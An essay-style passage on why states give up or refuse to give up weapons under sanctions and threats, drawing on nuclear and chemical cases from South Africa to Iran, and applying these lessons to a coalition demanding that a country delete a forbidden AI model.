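South Africa finished its first nuclear device in 1979 and its first bomb that an aircraft could carry in 1982. It eventually had six bombs. Soviet-backed forces were fighting nearby in Angola, where Cuba had sent troops, and South Africa had no powerful ally. It planned to reveal or test a bomb in a crisis so that the United States would step in, and didn't expect to win a war with the bombs themselves. "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running," said P. W. Botha, who led the country from 1978 to 1989.

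In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) traces the South African government's decisions through its own archives, the records of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and officials' recollections. The United States and others wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, open all its nuclear sites to inspectors, and end apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white minority rule. Washington stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in the mid-1970s, the UN imposed an arms embargo in 1977, and the US Congress passed broad sanctions over President Reagan's veto in 1986.

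By then the economy was in trouble. By one estimate, financial sanctions alone cost $15 billion to $27 billion. Between 1975 and 1991 the economy grew by about 1.6% a year and the population by 3%, so average income fell by roughly a fifth. Sanctions can't account for all of that decline, because the harshest ones came late and the government was also paying for a war.

In September 1985, South African ministers and the heads of the weapons agencies met to reconsider the nuclear programme. They scrapped plans to produce plutonium and kept to an earlier limit of seven weapons, but they also approved new facilities costing 36 million rand, over three times the programme's annual budget a few years before. That budget had at least doubled by the end of the decade. With inflation above 15% by then, the real increase may have been small or nonexistent, but the government clearly wasn't winding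 the programme down, since it built another warhead as late as 1989.

Pauly argues that South Africa's leaders believed the threats and felt the harm, but refused to join the treaty because they expected the sanctions to continue anyway. The 1986 law combined the nuclear and apartheid demands. When the foreign minister, Pik Botha, hinted that year that South Africa might join the treaty, an American ambassador told him that relief from the wider sanctions would depend on political reform. In the earlier formula, *q*, the chance of being sanctioned even after complying, was therefore close to 1. If sanctions cause 120 of harm and *q* is 0.9, complying avoids only 12 of it, and doubling the sanctions would raise that to 24.

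The archives don't fully settle whether this was the reason or an excuse. In a 1987 letter to the IAEA, the government blamed sanctions for its refusal to join the treaty. But several years earlier, a government committee had decided to drag out talks with the agency for as long as possible. A government that simply wanted to keep its bombs would also have had reason to complain about unfair treatment.

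### Why South Africa dismantled them

Botha had a stroke in 1989, and F. W. de Klerk became president that September. Waldo Stumpf, a senior nuclear official, recalled that de Klerk almost immediately told a small group that he would make the country democratic and dismantle the weapons. De Klerk approved the plan in November. Workers took the bombs apart in secret and had essentially finished by June 1991. South Africa joined the treaty in July, and that same week President George H. W. Bush lifted the 1986 law's sanctions.

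The end of the regional war removed much of the danger that South Africa's bombs were meant to counter. Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, but South Africa built its last warhead after that agreement, so peace alone doesn't seem to have changed the government's mind. The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, after the bombs had been dismantled, though some accounts cite its collapse as another reason.

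De Klerk also expected to lose power. He was about to release Nelson Mandela and legalize the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a free election. Pauly accepts the established view that the end of apartheid was the main reason South Africa disarmed, and that white leaders didn't want a Black-majority government to inherit the arsenal. If so, de Klerk would have had reason to destroy the bombs even without sanctions, because they would soon belong to his opponents.

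Some direct evidence also suggests that sanctions mattered. In December 1989, after a briefing on oil shortages and foreign debt, de Klerk told his cabinet that they could "hold out for another ten or fifteen years" but should negotiate before they had to. He instructed Stumpf to gain as much international credibility as possible from joining the treaty. He could expect more in return than Botha could, because he was giving way on apartheid at the same time.

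These statements need caution because much of the evidence comes from officials' later recollections, and wanting to rejoin the world is a more respectable motive to give than fear of Black rule. De Klerk's decision to join the treaty could reflect either pressure from sanctions or fear of an ANC government. Destroying the bombs was enough to keep them from the ANC, but the government kept the enriched uranium, which its successor would inherit, and joining the treaty placed that uranium under inspection.

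Botha and de Klerk both faced severe sanctions, yet Botha kept the bombs and de Klerk gave them up within two years of taking office, so economic pressure was not enough by itself. It may still have mattered indirectly, by helping to persuade de Klerk that apartheid could not last. If so, sanctions contributed to disarmament by weakening the political system that had built the bombs, and this took more than a decade from the first penalties.

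The reversal was also slow to verify. IAEA inspectors made 22 visits between 1991 and 1993, but the agency didn't conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. To be sure that no uranium was missing, inspectors had to open and measure every drum of waste.

South Africa didn't admit to having built nuclear bombs until March 1993. It had declared a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1991, but the inspectors avoided asking whether it had built bombs. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf said. Officials had kept quiet partly because they were watching what was happening to Iraq.

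### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons when it lost the Gulf War in early 1991. It had also learned to enrich uranium, though it hadn't built a nuclear bomb. A UN Security Council resolution that April made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up these weapons and programmes, and kept a near-total embargo in place. Before the war, Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals.

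Saddam Hussein's first instinct was to resume work on uranium enrichment, but Pauly writes that the threat of renewed force changed his mind. He let inspectors in but also ordered officials to destroy undeclared weapons in secret, along with many of the records. He hoped to admit only what the inspectors already knew, have them find nothing more, and see the embargo end quickly.

This plan destroyed the evidence that Iraq later needed. The inspectors soon found that Iraq's declarations were incomplete, and Iraq couldn't prove that the missing weapons were gone. It often admitted more only when the inspectors confronted it with evidence. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil had run weapons programmes, and when he defected in 1995, Iraq assumed that he would talk and so disclosed much more. Each late admission was true, but it showed that earlier statements had been false.

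Pauly thinks Saddam mainly feared that admitting more would bring more punishment. Other scholars have argued that Saddam stayed vague to make Iran, Israel or domestic rebels think he still had the weapons, but Pauly finds no new evidence for this in the captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. In August 1991, Saddam was already complaining that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". In 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping for relief, but again got none. The embargo lasted until 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded and found no stockpiles.

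The pressure worked in one sense, because Iraq destroyed finished weapons. But the sanctioning governments didn't know this, so they maintained a costly embargo and eventually fought a war over weapons that no longer existed. A government that secretly deleted a forbidden model and the records of where its copies had been could leave a coalition equally unsure.

The effect of the embargo is hard to separate from the effect of the war. The recordings show that Saddam badly wanted sanctions relief, and they are better evidence than his speeches because he was talking to his own advisers. But he made the main decision to disarm within months of a crushing defeat, under a resolution that threatened him with economic ruin and further attack.

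### Inherited warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and fewer than 100 in Belarus. By the end of 1996, all of them had gone to Russia. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) lists the transfers among the successes of American persuasion.

The three governments had the warheads on their territory but couldn't readily use them, because Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukraine might eventually have gained full control, but it would have had to pay for maintenance and accept isolation while its economy was collapsing. The weapons were therefore worth less to these governments than a similar arsenal would have been to a state that had built it.

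Ukraine bargained the hardest. In 1994 it agreed to give up the warheads in return for reactor fuel, American money and a memorandum in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar promises. Western governments applied some economic pressure by making aid and closer ties depend on progress, but this mostly meant withholding benefits that the new states hoped to receive. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022, so states would probably be less willing to accept a similar offer today.

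The nearest AI equivalent might be a country that hosts a foreign developer's encrypted model in its data centres but does not have the key. It might agree to delete the model in return for modest compensation.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States prepared to bomb Syrian government targets. Within weeks, Syria accepted a US-Russian plan, joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014.

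Western sanctions had been damaging the Syrian economy since 2011 without producing any such offer, so the threat of force probably mattered much more. But the strikes were not certain, because President Obama had asked Congress to approve them and seemed likely to lose the vote. Russia, Syria's main protector, also wanted the deal. The deal allowed President Bashar al-Assad to avoid American strikes and keep fighting the civil war with other weapons.

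Syria's disarmament was incomplete. UN-backed investigators concluded that the government used sarin again in April 2017, so it had either hidden some of its stock or made more.

### North Korea since 2006

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017, and the Council responded by banning most of the country's main exports and limiting its fuel imports. Neither these sanctions nor several rounds of talks have led it to give up any warheads. SIPRI estimates that it had about 60 in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier, according to a South Korean news report, 메트로신문's *北 핵탄두 1년 새 10개 늘어 60개 추정* (2026).

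North Korea says it will never disarm. In June, a government spokesperson called denuclearization an "irreversibly finalised matter" (AFP, *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'*, 2026). In September, the foreign minister said the country would keep its nuclear weapons forever (Hou, *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*, 2026), and a few days later her deputy told the UN General Assembly much the same (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026).

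President Trump wants to meet Kim Jong Un again, although CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again* (2026) notes that their three earlier summits produced no tangible results. Victor Cha, a former American official, thinks Trump may try to negotiate a formal end to the Korean War. Cha calls it "a very open question" whether that would lead to disarmament (O'Connor, *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea*, 2026).

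Public vows not to give in are weak evidence of what a government will do years later. In August 1985, P. W. Botha said that South Africa had never given in to outside demands and would not start. In January 1989, the CIA still expected no early change there, but de Klerk decided to dismantle the bombs later that year. The growth of North Korea's arsenal is better evidence of its intentions than its speeches are.

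North Korea's trade with China and Russia has weakened the sanctions, so the case is a poor test of what a complete embargo could do. Anderson and colleagues argue that the United States finds it far harder to coerce a state with a powerful patron. They add that North Korea's missiles can now reach the United States, which makes any American military operation riskier. North Korea's finished weapons therefore help protect it from the kind of threat that swayed Iraq and Syria. A forbidden AI model might not offer the same protection unless its owner could use it to do serious damage in return.

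### What the reversals have in common

The table's last column gives the strongest alternative to the view that economic pressure decided the outcome. For North Korea, where pressure failed, it gives the strongest alternative to the view that no sanctions could have worked.

| Case | What existed | Pressure | Inducement | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Six nuclear bombs | Trade, financial and nuclear sanctions | An end to isolation | Dismantled all six | The coming change of government |
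| Iraq, from 1991 | Chemical and biological weapons | Embargo, inspections, threat of renewed war | A promised end to the embargo | Destroyed the weapons, but others didn't believe it | Military defeat |
| Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, 1992–96 | Inherited nuclear warheads | Withheld aid and closer ties | Money, fuel and security promises | Sent all the warheads to Russia | They lacked the launch codes |
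| Syria, 2013–14 | About 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals | Threat of air strikes, existing sanctions | No strikes | Gave up the declared stock, but used sarin later | The threat of force |
| North Korea, since 2006 | A few bombs at first, about 60 now | Growing UN sanctions | Aid and summits | Kept building | Trade with China and Russia |

None of these cases clearly shows economic pressure alone making a state give up finished weapons. South Africa comes closest, but it gave up its weapons only after its leader changed, its war ended and its government prepared to hand over power. India and Pakistan kept their weapons despite the sanctions that followed their 1998 tests. The United States lifted most of those sanctions in 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan.

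Every government that gave up its weapons had come to see them as less useful or more dangerous to keep. De Klerk no longer had a war to fight and expected his opponents to take over the state. Ukraine would have had to pay to maintain missiles it couldn't fire. Saddam and Assad faced attack if they openly refused to disarm. South Africa and the former Soviet states had new leaders, unlike Iraq and Syria. Large offers seem to have mattered most in Ukraine.

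Petrovics studied attempts to reverse nuclear programmes between 1945 and 2012 and found that lasting offers of cooperation worked best and that coercion was the most likely to backfire. She suggests that a state also takes an offer of cooperation as a sign that the world is less hostile than it feared, whereas it sees a threat as confirming its reasons for wanting a weapon. But her measure of success includes small steps back by states that had never finished a weapon. States may also offer cooperation mainly to governments that already seem willing to give way. Her results therefore provide little evidence about finished arsenals.

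If we count South Africa under Botha, India, Pakistan and North Korea as failures of economic pressure, four cases are still too few to prove that it can't work. If sanctions alone had a one in four chance of making a state give up finished weapons, four attempts would all fail about 32% of the time. The cases do suggest that a coalition shouldn't expect success without some other change in its favor.

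Saying that a state gave up a weapon because the weapon had lost its value can also be circular, since the clearest sign of that loss is the state's decision to give it up. The explanation is more reliable when there is separate evidence of the change, such as the Cuban withdrawal from Angola or Moscow's control of the launch codes. A coalition facing a finished AI model could look for similar evidence before making its demand.

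## Why targets refuse: public humiliation and fear of further demands

A government may refuse a demand because giving in would humiliate it in public, or because it expects that giving in would bring another demand. These are H and F in the earlier numerical example, and they need different remedies. A sender can reduce the humiliation by keeping the concession quiet, but this doesn't reduce the fear of further demands, because the sender still knows that the government gave in.

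### Resistance to threats

Citizens and rivals can see a target retreat when it complies with a compellent threat, but not when it complies with a deterrent one. Sechser quotes the political scientist Robert Art, who thought compellence stirs a target's passions more than deterrence does because of "the pain and humiliation inflicted upon it".

People may also resist pressure to reassert a freedom they feel is under threat, a reaction psychologists call reactance. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes a research synthesis which found that forceful wording makes health messages less persuasive for this reason. *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (Powers and Altman, 2023) tested the idea on coercive threats in three experiments. Participants were less likely to back down when they faced a threat than when they had the same incentives without one. If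 governments react similarly, a chip embargo is less persuasive than its economic cost suggests, because it provokes resistance that the same shortage caused by an earthquake would not.

Actual harm can also make people more determined. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) gave Americans different accounts of a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. The sample was 1,761 people in five groups, according to World BEYOND War's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them*. Of those who read about an attack on the American military, 64% were willing to use force to back American claims, compared with 40% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, the true difference was probably between 17 and 31 percentage points.

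Dafoe and colleagues tested whether an attack hardens opinion only by revealing that the attacker is dangerous. One group read that two planes flying dangerously close to each other narrowly missed, and another read that they collided and the American pilot died. Both groups had similar beliefs about China's strength and intentions, but those who read about the collision wanted a stronger response and would accept higher economic costs. Another group read that a pilot had died in a storm on a routine patrol. They were no more determined than the control group, so a general wish to make a loss worthwhile can't explain the results. People who read about the attack or the collision put much more weight on punishing China and honoring the pilot. The evidence that they also cared more about America's reputation was weaker.

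An embargo doesn't kill a pilot, so it could affect opinion much less, and research in sanctioned countries is mixed. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), by Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit, reports that the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods from West Bank settlements made Israelis more supportive of hardline policies and more hostile toward Europe. Their survey experiment suggested that Israelis would support concessions only if a key ally imposed a comprehensive boycott. But Timothy Frye's survey experiments in Russia, published in 2019, found little sign that sanctions made people rally behind their leader. The labels were a very mild measure and may have insulted Israelis more than they hurt them. A coalition that starts with a token sanction could therefore provoke a backlash without putting much pressure on the target.

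### The next demand

In 431 BC, Sparta gave Athens an ultimatum demanding only a minor concession. Pericles, the Athenian leader, warned against yielding: "you will immediately be required to make another concession which will be greater". *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe, 2012) quotes this speech as an early example of a state going to war over its reputation. The political scientist Barry Posen has argued that only compellent threats raise the fear of further demands, because giving in to a deterrent threat doesn't invite them.

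F depends on how much giving in changes the chance of another demand. If the target expects a 50% chance of another demand after giving in and a 20% chance after resisting, and would lose 50 by meeting that demand, then F is (0.5 − 0.2) × 50, or 15.

Strong states usually make compellent threats against much weaker ones, yet the threats often fail. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) explains this with a model of crisis bargaining in which the target cares about its reputation. A target that gives in will look easy to coerce, and it counts this as a loss on top of whatever it hands over. A sender that anticipates this loss can make up for it by demanding less or offering a side payment, so that even a target that cares a lot about its reputation will give in. The threat fails if the sender underestimates the loss and offers too little. Sechser argues that strong senders are more likely to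 make this mistake.

The earlier example can illustrate his argument. In the one case where the target gave up a finished capability, it expected to avoid sanctions worth 96 by complying and to lose 65 (30 for the capability, 20 for humiliation and 15 for later demands, F). Suppose instead that the sender is a powerful state, and the target thinks it is 90% likely to return with another demand if the target yields and 10% likely if the target resists. If meeting that demand would mean a loss of 60, F rises to 48 and the total loss from complying rises to 98, so the target refuses. A sender that still thought F was 15 would expect the target to favor complying by a margin of 31, and would see no reason to add the small reward, worth just over 2, that would have changed the target's mind.

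A powerful sender could easily make this mistake. It may know that it doesn't plan to demand more, while the target knows only that it could. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) describe a related problem in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, that power makes threats more believable but promises of restraint less so.

A sender's strength doesn't always backfire, because a stronger sender can usually do more harm too. If the powerful state's sanctions were 10% harsher, the target would avoid losses of about 106 by complying, and it would give in.

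Sechser illustrates the model with Finland. In October 1939 the Soviet Union demanded Finnish territory near Leningrad and a naval base at Hanko, and offered in return about twice as much land in a less valuable area. Finland had fewer than four million people, but it refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on November 30. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory in the war, more than the Soviet Union had asked for, but remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Finland's leaders couldn't have known about the annexations when they refused, but the annexations suggest that their fear of further demands was reasonable.

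### How good the evidence is

In Sechser's data on threats of force, senders that outspent their targets militarily succeeded less often than other senders, as the model would predict. Several studies of deterrence have found instead that stronger states' threats are more likely to succeed. Fear of further demands could explain the difference, since a state that is deterred only holds back, which doesn't show that it will hand things over. But the studies chose their cases by different rules, which may account for some of the contrast.

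*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) tests more directly whether targets refuse because they fear further demands. If targets resist to discourage future challenges, they should give in more readily when they don't expect any. Data on more than 200 coercive threats supported this prediction.

Scholars also explain the failures of strong states in other ways. Pfundstein, in *Credibility is Not Enough*, argues that American threats have failed more often since the Cold War because the United States sacrifices little in making them or carrying them out. Phil Haun, in the introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War*, attributes some failures to demands so severe that meeting them would endanger the target. For sanctions, these explanations call for different responses. If Pfundstein is right, a coalition should show that it will accept heavy losses, but doing so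 would not reassure a target that fears further demands.

In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that most studies of nuclear compellence don't adequately account for how states select the disputes in which they make threats. Nuclear-armed states may therefore have a low success rate in Sechser's data because of the disputes they chose, not because targets feared what they might demand next.

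Scholars also disagree about whether backing down damages a reputation. Daryl Press argues that leaders judge a threat by the current balance of power and interests, not by the other side's past actions. Pfundstein, writing later as Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, concluded that the success of American threats hasn't depended on whether the United States carried out earlier ones, a view disputed in War on the Rocks. Her finding is about the sender's reputation, though, and a target that gives in might still get a reputation for yielding. Dafoe points out that it is hard to show that leaders don't draw such conclusions.

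When a coalition tries to predict a refusal, the beliefs of the target's leaders matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Mikhail Gorbachev later acknowledged that possible damage to the Soviet Union's reputation was one of the most important objections to leaving Afghanistan. Soviet troops eventually left, so the objection was not decisive.

Leaders probably care most about their reputations early on, when they have yet to establish one and expect to need it for years. Dafoe compared leaders' conduct in disputes early in their time in office with their own later conduct, and found differences consistent with this. New leaders might therefore be harder to compel with threats, although F. W. de Klerk was new in office when he gave up South Africa's bombs. He had inherited them and had them dismantled in secret, so the decision did little to make him look weak at the time.

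### Making it easier to give in

A sender can first make its demand in private. In the Cuban missile crisis, the most explicit American threat came from Attorney General Robert Kennedy in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the risk of provocation may explain why governments often make demands privately first and rarely make them explicit in public.

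The usual argument for making a threat public is that the leader then can't back down without embarrassment, which makes the threat more believable. This should help democracies most, because voters can punish their leaders. But in Sechser's data, democratic senders succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 42.1% for other senders. This is only indirect evidence, since the figures don't compare public threats with private ones. A public threat can also trap the sender. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022) notes that an opponent can ignore a red line.

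A coalition would find it harder to keep a threat secret than President Kennedy did. Many governments would have to agree on the sanctions, and some would need new laws, so the threat might leak before it reached the target. An embargo is public once it is in force, so a private demand has to come before the sanctions.

The target may also want a cover story. Developers regularly retire old models, so a government could say that a newer model had replaced the forbidden one, or that engineers had found a serious flaw in it. The story would be more convincing if the sender allowed six months for the deletion, but such a delay conflicts with the need for a deadline and gives the target more time to use the model or hide a copy.

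Secrecy also makes the deletion harder to verify, which can hurt the target as well as the sender. Saddam Hussein's secret disarmament is an extreme example. In the earlier case where the target complied, it came out 31 ahead by giving in. If a cover story reduced the humiliation from 20 to 5, but poor verification raised the chance of continued sanctions from 20% to 40%, the target would gain 15 from the reduced humiliation but lose 24 in expected sanctions relief, leaving it only 22 ahead.

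Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only to the governments involved. An AI coalition could agree to keep a deletion confidential for a fixed period, as South Africa kept quiet about its bombs until well after it had dismantled them. But other governments that knew about the violation would not see that it had been reversed, so the case would deter them less.

A demand is also less humiliating if it applies a general rule. Under a rule such as "every state must delete models above this size", the target does what other states do. South Africa could similarly present its disarmament as joining a treaty that most countries had already joined. A rule can also reduce the fear of further demands by setting in advance how much the coalition will demand. But the coalition would have to delete its own models above the limit, and it might be unwilling to do so. Better training methods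 will also probably force governments to lower any limit on computation, and a target could see each revision as the further demand it had feared.

Mutual concessions give the target something to show for its retreat. To end the Cuban missile crisis, the United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. The secret promise made the deal worth more to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but he could use only the public one to defend his retreat. If a coalition agreed to close one of its own large data centres in exchange for a deletion, it would have to do so openly to save the target's face, and would then have to answer its own critics.

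A smaller demand would compensate the target for its damaged reputation, as Sechser suggests, but it may weaken the sender's position. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024) models negotiations in which both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict. In the model, a high demand makes the sender look more determined, while a compromise offer leads the other side to expect further concessions. States still make such offers because a deal can outweigh this disadvantage. A coalition that first demands the deletion of an AI model and every smaller model derived from it, then settles for the original alone, should therefore expect the target to test whether the coalition would settle for even less.

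### A great power and its leading model

Evidence about threats against great powers is thin. Sechser's data contain 242 sender-target pairs, with a threat from several senders counted as several pairs. The target was a major power in only 36 pairs, and in 20 of those the sender was one too. *Contra Schelling* argues that growing interdependence has made coercion by dominant states less effective, and that China's rise has brought it to a kind of parity with the United States. A country that can retaliate against the coalition is harder to coerce, regardless of how much it cares about its reputation.

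A great power, however, may have less reason than Finland did to fear endless demands, because it could still defend itself after giving in once. But if the model is central to its cyber defenses or weapons research, deleting it could make the next demand harder to resist, and F could be very large.

The humiliation would probably be greater for a great power, because more countries look to it for protection or leadership. The humiliation also depends heavily on whether the model is public. If a country's best-known AI service disappeared, millions of people would notice and the government would have to explain why, but a model that only a few hundred researchers had used could vanish without the public learning it existed.

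The best time for a private demand is therefore between the end of training and the model's release. At that point the government has not yet boasted about the model, no customers depend on it, and fewer copies are likely to exist. To act in time, the coalition would have to detect the run early and agree on its response in advance, since the developer could release the model within days.

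## Demands to stop compared with demands to undo

A demand can fail because it asks for too much, even if it reaches the target privately and at the right moment. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, distinguish three demands a sender can make of a state that has already acted: to stop short of its goal, to undo what it has done, or to change its government. George thought each was harder to achieve than the one before. P. W. Botha's South Africa faced the second and third demands at the same time and met neither.

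A larger demand gives the target more reason to resist, and it can weaken the sender's resolve if it goes beyond what the sender considers vital. For example, a coalition might stay united behind a demand that a country not train a larger model, but split over a demand that it delete its existing model because some members think that model is harmless.

### Why a freeze is easier to accept

A freeze is a demand that the target go no further. The target keeps what it has built, gives up only future gains, and can resume if the deal breaks down.

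In the earlier numerical example, a target that had finished a capability worth 100 refused to give it up, because it would have avoided sanctions worth 48 but lost 135. Suppose the sender asks only that it not build a successor, which would add 50 in value and cost 30 to build. By complying, the target gives up a net gain of 20. It can say that it never planned a successor, so the embarrassment of backing down falls from 20 to 5, while the fear of later demands stays at 15. The target's total loss from complying is now 40, which is less than 48, so it accepts the freeze under a threat that was far too small to make it surrender the capability.

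Loss aversion also makes a freeze easier to accept than a rollback. Levy notes an exception when the target already counts the future gain as its own. A government might see next year's AI model that way if it had announced the model and planned its cyber defenses around it.

A demand to stop is easier to comply with, but it leaves the existing capability in place, along with whatever danger it poses, and the target may end the freeze once it has collected its relief. The violator also keeps its reward, which other states will notice. Suppose a state knows before it builds that the sender will settle for a freeze. It gains a net 60 from building, then accepts the freeze and loses 5 from embarrassment, 15 from fear of later demands and 24 from the 20% chance that sanctions hit it anyway. It ends up 16 ahead, whereas the original threat would have left it 12 behind. Because the state expects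 a lenient demand afterwards, the threat no longer prevents the violation.

The sender could restore deterrence by imposing penalties worth more than 16 and keeping them in force whatever the violator does next. The violator would suffer them whether or not it accepted the freeze, so they wouldn't reduce its reason to accept.

### North Korea's plutonium, 1994 to 2002

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down a small reactor at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger ones. It also left about 8,000 spent fuel rods, with enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, in storage under international inspection. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. North Korea didn't have to hand over any plutonium it had already extracted, which American intelligence thought might be enough for one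 or two bombs. It would dismantle the frozen sites only when the new reactors were finished.

The freeze held for eight years, as Nicholas Miller writes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). The small reactor could produce about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so the agreement prevented perhaps eight bombs from that reactor alone. The two unfinished reactors would have produced far more, but they decayed so badly during the freeze that North Korea never completed them. For those two reactors, the demand to stop had much the same effect as a demand to undo.

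The agreement covered plutonium, but North Korea secretly began work on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. Miller says this violated the spirit of the deal, but came after the United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. When the agreement collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor. In 2003 it said it had extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The freeze did not disarm North Korea, but it delayed the weapons program considerably by preventing eight more years of plutonium production. Nothing changed in those years to make North Korea want the weapons less, whereas the approaching end of white rule had that effect in South Africa.

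### Iran's partial rollback

Iran's dispute with other governments has centred on uranium enrichment, in which fast-spinning centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. A few percent is enough for most power reactors, while bombs usually need about 90%.

*The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (Acton 2026) describes how two early freezes failed. In 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend all enrichment activities. It kept making centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran thought the deal allowed this, but the Europeans thought the deal banned it, and the deal collapsed in less than a year. A second suspension, in 2004, defined the banned activities more precisely but also committed Iran to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean that Iran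 would give up enrichment permanently. Iran did not interpret it that way, and the deal collapsed the following year.

In 2005 the Europeans turned down a phased plan from Iran that would have begun with about 3,000 centrifuges. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000. An interim deal that November mostly froze its nuclear program. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and installed no more centrifuges, in exchange for limited sanctions relief that included $4.2 billion of its own frozen money. It also agreed to dilute or convert its uranium enriched to nearly 20%, which was a small rollback.

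The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran agreed with six powers in 2015, went much further. Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300 kilograms. It also filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. But Iran kept the right to enrich uranium up to 3.67%, most of the dismantled centrifuges went into monitored storage, and many of the limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years.

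Acton attributes the agreement's success to its 159 pages of detail. President Trump's director of national intelligence judged in 2018 that Iran was complying, three months before Trump withdrew from the agreement. After the United States reimposed sanctions, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposed the agreement, blames the 2013 freeze that came before it, arguing that the freeze conceded "token enrichment" and that temporary concessions became permanent leverage for Iran (FDD, 2026). Iran did keep its enrichment programme, but it had installed the 19,000 centrifuges before it won that concession, so much of its leverage came from what it had already built.

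### The demand for zero enrichment

In 2025 the Trump administration demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Talks began in April with a 60-day deadline. When the deadline passed, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States then bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. UN sanctions returned in September through snapback, a rule in the 2015 agreement that allowed suspended sanctions to resume without a new agreement.

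Neither the bombs nor the sanctions made Iran accept zero enrichment. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that in February 2026 American negotiators told Iran to dismantle the three sites and hand its remaining enriched uranium to the United States, under terms that would never expire. Iran refused but was willing to discuss lowering enrichment to 1.5% or pausing it for some years. An official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* described a similar offer of a pause followed by limited, monitored enrichment for reactor fuel. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, thought a deal was "within our reach". Two days later the United States and Israel began a much larger war, in which they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

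By April the US and Iran disagreed about how long Iran should freeze enrichment. Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026) reported that the US wanted 20 years and Iran had offered a single-digit number, which NDTV's *US Wanted 20-Year Freeze On Iran's Nuke Dreams* put at up to five. A 20-year freeze is hard to distinguish from giving up the programme, since most of the engineers would have moved on or retired before it ended.

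The memorandum that the two presidents signed in June required still less of Iran. Under the text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), Iran must keep the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme until a final deal. Its stockpile of enriched uranium would at minimum be diluted inside the country, by a method still to be agreed, and the two sides would "discuss" enrichment. The United States promised immediate waivers for Iranian oil exports and a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Pakistan's prime minister, who had mediated, also signed, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026).

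Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’*, pointed out that the memorandum left enrichment and the stockpile for later. Acton complained that it didn't define the status quo. For example, Iran might dig out buried uranium and call the work environmental protection, and Washington would call it a violation.

No final deal followed, and fighting resumed in July. In October, Vice President JD Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) suggested that Washington might have dropped its demand for zero enrichment. A senior Iranian official rejected even a reduction and called the right to enrich a red line, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TEHRAN DRAWS RED LINE*. On November 12, Trump said the United States didn't need a deal,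 according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

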